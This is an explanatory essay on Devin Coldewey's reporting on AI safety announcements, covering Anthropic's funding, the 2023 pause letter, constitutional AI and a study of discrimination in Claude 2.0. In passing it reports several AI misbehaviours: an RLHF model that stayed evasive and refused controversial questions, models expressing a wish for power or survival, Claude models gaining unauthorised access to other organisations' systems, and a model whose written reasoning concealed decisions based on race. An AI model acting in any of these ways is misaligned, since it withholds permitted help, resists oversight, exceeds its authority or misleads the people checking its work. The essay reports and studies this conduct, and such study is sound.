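# Devin Coldewey's reporting on AI companies' safety announcements

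## Coldewey's work at TechCrunch and his early reports on AI, 2022 to spring 2023

Devin Coldewey is a Seattle-based writer and photographer who covered technology and science for TechCrunch, an American news site about start-ups and the technology industry. Between 2022 and 2024, he wrote several stories there on announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI about the safety of their AI systems. Most people learn of such announcements from the press, so they depend on how reporters handle them. This account relies on independent pages that list or discuss his articles, not on the articles themselves.

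On his undated personal site, Coldewey adds that he has written for MSNBC.com, NBC News and DPReview, and has appeared on radio and television. The stories he lists as his latest include pieces on an Apple advertisement, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the internet pioneer Robert Kahn and the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives its models. A good part of that list is about AI, but he was a generalist who covered AI safety among many other subjects.

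### What a safety claim is about

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind. A model trained on internet text can continue a conspiracy theory as fluently as a recipe, because this first stage of training does nothing to make its answers true or harmless.

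Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The model first writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

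1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means that raters prefer A about 88% of the time. In the last step the developers adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model free to chase the score can end up with strange text that scores well and that no rater would like.

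The result is a model that gives the kind of answer raters liked, which is not quite the same as a safe model. Raters miss subtle errors. They may also prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and the reward model only approximates them in the first place. (Anthropic's later method, constitutional AI, has the model itself judge answers, guided by written principles.)

A reporter who receives an announcement that a model is "safer" can do little to test the claim that day. The company holds the model and has chosen which tests to publish. If there is a product to try, a short trial can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, a reporter who types in fifty prompts has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a service that handles a million prompts a day would give about a thousand dangerous answers. Outside researchers could help, but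 on the first day they have rarely had access to the model or time to read the paper. Some claims concern research that the company has yet to do, which nobody can check for years.

### The money behind Anthropic

Anthropic's funding round of April 2022 produced a claim of that last kind. Coldewey had covered the company since its first public announcement. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits him with a TechCrunch story of 28 May 2021, whose headline called the company "the new AI research outfit from OpenAI's Dario Amodei", with $124 million "to burn". Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had been vice presidents at OpenAI. In its announcement that day, Anthropic (2021) promised to spend the money on large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning that people can direct them and understand how they work, and that they keep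 behaving well when conditions change.

The second story, which the EA Forum also lists under his name, appeared on 29 April 2022 as "Anthropic's quest for better, more explainable AI attracts $580M". SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the same day that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder and chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. The headline on Coldewey's story mentions the research aim before the money, but editors often write headlines, and this one does not show whether he questioned that aim in the story.

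Anthropic, which had about 40 staff at the time, said the money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a great deal of computing power. The announcement also listed work the company had already done. Its researchers had begun to reverse-engineer small language models mathematically, working out from a model's internal numbers what computation it performs. They had developed basic techniques for making large models "helpful and harmless", followed these with reinforcement learning, and released a dataset so that other laboratories could train models on human preferences. They had also analysed how the performance of large models can change suddenly, which the company gave as a reason to study safety at scale.

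In April 2022, outsiders could check some of these items much more easily than others. Other researchers could download the dataset and read the papers, but nobody could check the plan for the new money, which was to build large models with better built-in safeguards that would need less correction after training. Anthropic was fairly candid about the difficulty, saying it still had to develop tools for looking inside models "to be confident that the safeguards actually work". That was probably the most useful sentence in the announcement for reporters, because a developer that still needs such tools cannot yet give full assurance about its own safeguards, and a journalist on deadline is in a much worse position to judge them.

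The announcement also included an argument that favoured the company's business. If some dangers appear only in large models, then safety research requires large models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei said the company would examine the "unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". The reasoning may well be right, but it is also what a company that wants to build large models would like investors to believe.

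FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Semafor later reported that the exchange appeared to own $500 million worth of Anthropic stock at the time of the bankruptcy. By the time of the report, the bank handling the collapse was offering shares to investors, because the AI boom had made the stake perhaps FTX's most valuable remaining asset. The stake shows how much of Anthropic's early money was tied to one backer, whose name was in the announcement from the start, though it has no bearing on the quality of the company's research.

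### The pause letter and the ethicists' reply

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round and joined the second, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 FLI published the open letter that led to Coldewey's next story on the subject. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) cites his TechCrunch article from that month about AI ethicists who responded to the letter. The ethicists issued their statement on 31 March, so he must have published the article within a day.

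The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

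In its letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly argued that developers were racing to build systems that not even they could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that society should not find out only afterwards whether this was a mistake. FLI asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should automate away fulfilling jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter. It had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* now gives 31,810.

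The letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The paper criticises large language models for their environmental costs and biases, and its title compares them to parrots that string words together without understanding. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. In a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they objected that alarm and hype about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these. They traced the emphasis to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores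 the harm AI systems already do.

Gebru and colleagues named three such harms, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes: "worker exploitation and massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies take, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems. They added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make the decisions.

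The two sides agreed on remedies more than their tone suggests. Both wanted watermarking and liability, and neither wanted unelected technology executives to decide alone. The ethicists charged that the letter addressed none of the present harms. This is true of exploited workers and data taken without permission, which the letter never mentions, but not of synthetic media, since machine-made propaganda is the first risk it lists.

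FLI and the ethicists disagreed about what talk of future danger does in the present. FLI held that a loss of control might be irreversible, so precautions have to come before proof. The ethicists held that such talk does harm by making the product look more capable than it is, encouraging users to trust it, and shifting blame from the company to the machine. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces this passage: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The two positions are compatible, because a system can be hazardous and a reputation for hazardous power can still help to sell it.

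*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reports that some other critics thought a pause would hand China the lead, while others, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, feared the precedent of governments halting a technology they did not understand. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the ethicists, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the complaint that some leading signatories of the 2023 letters ran the companies that could have paused. The complaint fits a later, shorter statement on extinction risk better than the pause letter, whose list of prominent signatories includes the head of Stability AI but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

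Park and Tegmark concluded instead that quarrels between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones help the AI industry. In their model, a movement to restrict AI, split into m parts, fights a series of battles against an opposing movement that is s times as strong and split into n parts. The movement to restrict AI wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). If its opponents are twice as strong and split in two, a united movement wins the whole contest one time in three, and a movement split in two wins one time in five. The arithmetic is sound, but the model assumes that everyone in the movement wants the same outcome. The ethicists denied this when they said the letter was helping to sell the technology. Max Tegmark was also FLI's president and had signed the letter.

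The companies did not pause, but the idea returned in July 2026 in a letter from employees of leading AI laboratories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributed the letter's wide support partly to careful drafting, because the signatories asked for the groundwork for a possible later intervention, not an immediate one, and wrote of "pacing" development instead of pausing it. By then the US government was itself restricting models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials assessed its capabilities. These restrictions make it harder to dismiss the 2023 letter as hype about what such systems might do. They do not answer the ethicists' point about accountability, and Fortune said they came with few rules and little transparency.

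### Four questions for a report on a safety claim

A reporter cannot settle most of this on the day of an announcement, but can give readers what they need to judge it. We can ask four questions to check whether a report does this.

1. Does the reporter attribute the claim? "Anthropic says its models are more steerable" leaves the company answerable for the statement. Without the first two words, the reporter is vouching for it.
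2. Does the reporter explain the method? Readers who know that RLHF rewards the answers raters prefer can work out for themselves what it might miss.
3. Does the reporter note the company's interest? Anthropic was raising $580 million on the strength of its safety research. The same question applies to campaigners and their donors.
4. Does the reporter cite anyone outside the company? The outsider need not be neutral, as the ethicists were not, but should know the subject well enough to say what the announcement leaves out.

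## Anthropic's constitutional AI announcement of 2023 and its coverage

On 9 May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it used to train Claude, which it called a constitution. No independent source names Coldewey, or anyone else, as the author of a TechCrunch report on the announcement, so there is no basis for crediting him with one. ETCentric's news digest *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude* quoted Wired and The Verge on the story and mentioned TechCrunch only for a different one, without a byline. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) names James Vincent as the author of The Verge's report. The coverage is still useful for judging Coldewey's own stories, because it shows how other reporters handled a safety claim they could have checked against a detailed paper on the method, which Anthropic's researchers had released almost five months earlier.

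### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic developed the method partly because its own assistant was too evasive. Its human raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so RLHF produced a model that often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. RLHF also uses tens of thousands of human choices, and nobody can read them all and say what values they teach the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the method, adds that RLHF leaves a model's ethics to "random crowdworkers".

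In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human choices about harm with short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages. One of their test requests, for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, illustrates each stage.

The first stage begins with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. Asked about stealing, it recommended a busy time of day and small items such as candy and batteries. The researchers' program then picked one of the 16 principles at random and prompted the model to criticise its answer against that principle. The model wrote that it had given practical advice on committing a crime. When prompted to rewrite the answer accordingly, it advised against theft and suggested food banks.

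The program ran this loop four times, with a new random principle each time, and the later rounds changed little. Some of the critiques were odd. In the fourth, the model objected that talk of illegality might be "too intense for young children", although nothing in the request suggested a child, and it dropped the point about the law from its answer. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate, and that large models did about as well when they revised without a critique. They kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That seems optimistic, since a critique that is often wrong and barely affects the result is poor evidence of why the model changed its answer.

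The researchers collected revised answers to 182,831 harmful prompts, about three quarters of which a language model had written. They then took a model that had only been trained on internet text and trained it on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

In the second stage, this newly trained model writes two answers to the same request. Suppose that answer A refuses in one line, while answer B refuses, explains the harm to shop staff and mentions food banks. Another model, the feedback model, receives the request, both answers and a principle, for example to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The program does not need a written verdict. It reads off how likely the feedback model thinks "A" and "B" are as the next word. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the preference for B is

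0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75

The researchers train a preference model on many such preferences and use it as the reward model is used in RLHF. By the RLHF formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3). The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually ended in a clear choice, so the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and an assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target lead in any single comparison to about 0.4 points at most.

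Humans still played a large part in the training. They wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, along with the AI's 182,831 comparisons of harm.

When asked about stealing from a grocery store, the finished assistant refused and said that theft harms employees and customers. It suggested assistance programmes, a job or help from family, and said it cared about the user's wellbeing. The RLHF model Anthropic used for comparison replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

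### The comparison with RLHF

To measure the difference, crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, people prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. The constitutional models were less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores without tabulating them, so the size of the difference is harder to determine than its direction.

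The design favoured the new method in one respect. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The RLHF model was trained on the choices of earlier raters, who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this change and suspect that it lowered the RLHF model's score. An RLHF model trained on new choices made under the same instruction would have allowed a fairer comparison.

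The researchers also ran a check that did not depend on this instruction, in which a separate model scored answers to 64 hand-picked prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Both the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained for harmlessness became less harmful as training went on. After comparing samples from the two, the researchers described the constitutional model as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". This is probably the fairest summary of the experiment, and it is a more modest claim than saying the model was safer.

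Bai and colleagues also reported that with too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. They warned that the method would make it easier to train malicious systems, and that developers who need less human feedback might release models that few people had observed in use.

Later evidence is mostly favourable, at least for large models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites studies in which models trained with AI feedback were more harmless than models trained with RLHF alone, reasoned better on some tasks and made up fewer facts. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes a trial on a much smaller model, Llama 3-8B, whose own revisions might be too poor for it to learn from. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the small model degenerated, and that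 the method generally makes models somewhat less helpful.

### What Anthropic published in May 2023

Most of the principles in Claude's constitution tell a model to choose one response over another. Anthropic drew them from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow, and its own research. It also added a group of principles meant to encourage the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Colwell, in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic's Claude*, could not establish the source of this last group.

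Apple's terms of service are a reasonable source of principles because they cover online data privacy, which the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not. Under one principle based on them, the model should choose the response with the least "personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". Anthropic arrived at other principles by trial and error. For instance, when the model became too judgmental, the company added a principle against that.

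Anthropic was open about several limits. It called the constitution "neither finalized nor is it likely the best it can be" and said only that the principles "appear to work fairly well". A month earlier, Anthropic's policy memo *Constitutional AI* had advertised a "win-win situation" in which models became both more helpful and more harmless, but it also warned that the method is no substitute for thorough testing before release. A footnote pointed out that the principles in the research paper were not the ones used for Claude. Readers could now see what Anthropic wanted from Claude, but the paper's experiment could not show how well Claude had learned it, because the crowdworkers had judged models trained on a different constitution.

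### How reporters handled the claim

The four questions for a report on a safety claim are whether the reporter attributes the claim, explains the method, notes the company's interest and cites someone outside the company. Three reports on the announcement do unevenly on the first two and poorly on the last two.

Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* attributes the claim of better performance to the company, then jokes that everything is now "reportedly better than ever". The joke suggests doubt but gives no reason for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* also attributes the main claim, under an equally wry headline. VentureBeat endorses more of the company's case directly. It calls constitutional AI "one promising path" and treats Anthropic's willingness to revise the document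 as proof of the company's commitment, though it concedes that such constitutions are "not a panacea".

The Decoder explained the method most clearly, setting out both stages in a few sentences. Engadget explained RLHF well, including the toll on the people who have to read disturbing output. But it wrote that an AI had replaced the human in the loop, which is true only of the judgments about harm. VentureBeat described the constitution as values that Claude "must follow when interacting with users", which suggests that the model consults a set of rules as it answers. The principles actually shaped Claude during training and could not guarantee how it behaved afterwards. Wired, as ETCentric quotes it, correctly said that the method does not give an AI hard rules it cannot break. VentureBeat also wrongly said that Claude could generate images.

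Anthropic's commercial interest got little attention. The Decoder said the company hoped the constitution would set its model apart. VentureBeat mentioned the $124 million Anthropic raised in 2021 but not the far larger round of 2022, and Engadget did not mention the company's funding. Gulf News' *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values to read* did better by identifying Anthropic in its first sentence as a start-up backed by Google's owner and Claude as a rival to ChatGPT.

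The three reports were skeptical mostly in tone, and none quoted anyone outside Anthropic on the method. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the company's own researchers had chosen the principles, and added that a private company should not "dictate what values should ultimately guide AI". A critic could have asked why Anthropic was then doing so. The limits of the evidence were also easy to find, but none of the reports mentions the changed instructions to raters, the stock phrases or the footnote about the different principles.

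### From a list to an explanation

Kaplan's remark led to an experiment in October 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) reports that the public's version shared roughly half its concepts and values with Anthropic's. Models trained on the two still did about equally well on language and mathematics, and human raters found them equally helpful and harmless. Anthropic conceded that its staff had used some subjective judgment in turning the public's statements into principles suitable for training.

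If raters see no difference when half the content changes, either the exact list matters less than expected or the tests were too coarse to show its effect. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that adding principles did not raise harmlessness scores, although it made the revisions more varied. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), another Anthropic paper, tested the single instruction to "do what's best for humanity". Models trained with it were significantly less likely to express a wish for power or survival, which suggests that the broad instruction covered cases nobody had listed.

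On 21 January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a document of about 23,000 words, more than eight times the length of the 2023 version. It explains to Claude what it is, how it should behave and why. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" if they are to show good judgment in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". Some fixed prohibitions remain, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that they include a ban on helping with biological weapons. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce training data and to rank responses.

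In a passage that *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* quotes, Anthropic admits that judgment adapts to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It is much harder for an outsider to check whether an answer shows practical wisdom than whether it discloses private information. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, grants that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but finds the document detailed enough to help in interpreting Claude's decisions, because it defines terms, ranks priorities and gives examples. Anthropic argues that rules fail in unforeseen situations, and that it has kept firm ones where a mistake would be catastrophic. That division is reasonable, but it leaves most everyday conduct to judgment, which is hard to check.

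Shany also credits the company with the awkward disclosure that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users. Lawfare points to a passage that limits this precedence by letting Claude refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them unethical enough. This protects users from serious wrongs but does little for them in an ordinary conflict of interest, where the company can put itself first without doing anything unethical.

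*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) called the 2023 arrangement "private" constitutional AI, and the label still fits because Anthropic can amend the document whenever it likes. The company says it expects to find parts of the text misguided and will revise them. As a modest check on this power, the blogger Zvi asked in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, who is in charge of shaping Claude's character, before any change, and say publicly when it overrules either of them.

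Training Claude on the principles in the document does not guarantee that it will follow them. *Living constitutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used constitutional AI for every Claude model and trains the current ones on the new text, but Anthropic has also published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that in January Anthropic had promised to be open about any gap between its models' behaviour and the constitution. Askell told Lawfare that publishing the constitution also serves this purpose, because without the text people cannot necessarily tell whether a model's behaviour is what its developer intended.

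## Coldewey's report on Anthropic's discrimination study, December 2023

In December 2023, Anthropic researchers published a study of whether Claude 2.0 treated people differently because of their age, race or gender when making decisions about them. Coldewey covered the study under a headline that described Anthropic's "latest tactic to stop racist AI" as asking it "'really really really really' nicely". Birchtree's *LLMs can be quick to discriminate*, an undated blog post, quotes the headline and two passages from the article.

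Coldewey grants that alignment matters when AI models make decisions about finance and health, and asks how anyone can reduce the biases a model picks up from its training data. He jokingly describes Anthropic's suggestion as asking the model to "please, please not discriminate or someone will sue us", and adds, "Yes, really."

In the other passage, Coldewey reports that changing a person's race, age and gender in decisions such as "granting a work visa" changed the model's answers. Being Black led to the strongest discrimination "far and away", followed by being Native American and then being non-binary. Claude 2.0 favoured all three groups, but Coldewey does not mention this in the passage, and most readers would probably assume the opposite.

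The blogger at Birchtree apparently got the direction wrong too, treating the result as evidence that discrimination against minority groups is "baked into" models trained on human writing. Coldewey may have explained the direction elsewhere in the article, but if so, the blogger missed it. The phrase "racist AI" is defensible, since a model that favours people because of their race is still discriminating, and the researchers wanted to remove discrimination both for and against racial groups. But a reader who thinks Claude turned Black applicants away has misunderstood the main finding, which was that Claude favoured them.

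### How the researchers measured discrimination

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write most of the test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The model came up with 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to offer someone a job or pay an insurance claim. For each one, it wrote a paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, and a yes-or-no question in which "yes" was meant to be the good outcome for that person. The researchers filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, five races and three genders, which gave 135 versions of each scenario and 9,450 prompts in all. A second set of prompts used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

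Take the work visa. Suppose an applicant has a job offer and good references, and the prompt asks whether to grant the visa. When the applicant is a 60-year-old white man, the reference case in the study, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and "no" a probability of 0.20. The odds of "yes" are then 3 to 1. When the same applicant is a 60-year-old Black man, suppose the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.16, so that the odds are 4 to 1. The difference on the scale the researchers used is

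ln(4) − ln(3) ≈ 0.29

A positive number means the model favours the second applicant, and zero means it treats the two alike. The probabilities here are invented, but the calculation follows the study's method. Tamkin and colleagues calculated the discrimination score for a characteristic by estimating its average effect across all the scenarios, using a regression that allowed for some requests being easier to grant than others.

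Without any added instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid prejudice and may have overcorrected, though the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

The test had faults that make the exact scores less reliable. Christian and Mazor (2026) examined the dataset before reusing it in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, and noted that human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 scenarios. In two scenarios, one of which asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently, "yes" was bad for the person. In another, the prompt gave the gender of a therapist and the race of the patient as if they were one person.

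More seriously, other words changed along with the demographics. In a scenario about military recruitment, a 60-year-old white woman was "elderly", while a 60-year-old Black woman was "young". A model that favors the second recruit may be reacting to the adjective. Some of the ages were absurd, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and a 100-year-old recruit with "great potential". The US military has an age limit, so a model that turns down the 100-year-old is applying the rules, and part of the apparent discrimination against older people may have been legitimate.

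Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 of the scenarios with fixed wording and left age out. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, still gave more favourable answers about Black people, so faulty wording probably does not explain the whole pattern. A rerun on Claude 2.0 would be better evidence.

A model may also change its answer when any part of a prompt changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they switched the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. They then ran Anthropic's test on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared each change of age, race or gender with a rewording of about the same size.

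The larger Llama model leaned the same way as Claude 2.0. Changing a white person to a Black one raised its score by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes that Yang and colleagues tested had a significantly larger effect than the rewording. They point out that this does not contradict the result for Claude 2.0, which is a different model. Their comparison also measures only how far answers move, not in which direction. Rewording should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, whereas both Llama models leaned, on average, towards every non-white group. The test could therefore miss a modest but consistent preference that could still matter to the people it affects.

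### Did asking nicely work?

Tamkin and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. In some, they wrote that it was "really" important that demographics not influence the decision, using "really" once, twice or four times. Coldewey took his headline from these prompts. In others, they told the model that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to decide as if nobody had mentioned the person's demographics. They also tried asking the model to reason in writing about how to avoid bias before it answered.

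Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), a policy memo with the same title as the paper, reports that all these techniques reduced discrimination but only two nearly eliminated it. These were stating that discrimination is illegal and telling the model to pretend that the prompt contained no demographic information. The paper puts the remaining score for these two at about 0.15, which in the visa example would mean a 78% chance of "yes" for the Black applicant against 75% for the white one. The researchers plotted the scores for the other instructions without giving figures in the text, so the exact effect of each extra "really" is hard to determine.

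Repeating "really" four times was therefore not the most effective technique, but the legal reminder was also emphatic. Its wording, reproduced in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), says it is "really really important" that demographics do not influence the decision, rules out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them, and warns of "negative legal ramifications for us". The emphasis may have helped but does not seem to have been necessary, because the instruction to ignore demographics did about as well without a "really really".

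Coldewey's line about someone suing is thus closer to the result than his headline. The remedy sounds silly, as both suggest, but it worked on this test. The researchers also checked that the instructions had not lowered the discrimination score by making the decisions worse, as would happen if the model said yes to everyone. With the two best instructions, the new decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones.

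VentureBeat's *Anthropic leads charge against AI bias and discrimination with new research* went to the other extreme, calling the study "seminal" and crediting it with a "comprehensive strategy" for fairer AI. This is generous for a few sentences added to a prompt and tested on one company's model. Coldewey's mockery at least encourages readers to ask whether such a simple fix can be enough.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that a good result on their test was not sufficient grounds for using a model for the decisions they studied, and that governments and societies should influence whether models are used this way instead of leaving the choice to individual companies. They acknowledged that they had looked at only a few characteristics, and at short descriptions of people instead of documents such as CVs. Anthropic said in its memo that it did not "endorse or permit" the use of its models for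 high-risk automated decisions, but that it expected others to increasingly adopt language models for them.

The company was less cautious about the remedy, describing prompting in the memo as a "dial" for controlling discrimination and suggesting that it may lead to "safer deployment paths". An employer could easily take this to mean that adding the right sentence to a prompt makes a model fair. Coldewey's joke is a reasonable response to that suggestion, though not to the paper's position on real decisions.

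### Later evidence on prompts as a remedy

Karvonen and Marks tested the remedy on hiring, using real CVs from people in IT. They changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. With Anthropic's legal reminder in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for 82.4% of Black candidates and 81.1% of white ones. The reminder seemed to work as well as it had in 2023.

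The researchers then added details that an employer might include, naming Meta and the job's locations and pasting in a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same reminder, Claude recommended 70.0% of Black candidates and 62.9% of white ones, widening the gap from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The gap rose from 0.5 to 7.1 points for GPT-4o and from 1.4 to 10.8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, again in favour of Black candidates. All three models also favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the preference, but it was about as strong without them.

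The models also accepted fewer candidates once they had the extra details. This probably put more people near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the answer. That may explain some of the increase, but it doesn't make the result less concerning for employers, who often interview only a small share of applicants.

In another version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before deciding. Its decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the problem. For one CV, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", citing her long experience and engineering degree, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same experience and degree.

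Christian and Mazor asked whether a model told to ignore race and gender answers as it would without knowing them. People find this difficult, but researchers can easily check whether a model does it by removing the details and asking again. The table shows how far the model's answers were, on average, from those it gave without the details, on the same scale as the discrimination score but regardless of direction.

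| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions somewhat reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the request to imagine not knowing, which resembles one of Anthropic's two best prompts, moved them furthest. The figures may exaggerate the practical effect, since a change from a 99.9% chance of "yes" to 99.99% counts as a move of 2.3. Even so, an instruction can make a model treat two groups more equally while changing what it decides about both.

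The check in Anthropic's study could miss this. The 92% correlation compared the new decisions with the original ones, which the model had made when given the person's demographics. A correlation also stays the same if every answer becomes more favourable by the same amount. Prompts that looked harmless in 2023 might therefore have made the model more or less likely to say yes overall, which matters to a lender deciding how many loans to approve.

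*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several other prompting methods across different models and found that none consistently stopped the models' existing biases from carrying over into their answers.

Christian and Mazor instead recommend letting the model send the request, without the race and gender, to a fresh copy of itself and see what the copy decides. The copy may still be able to guess the missing details. When Karvonen and Marks removed the demographic signals but added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse.

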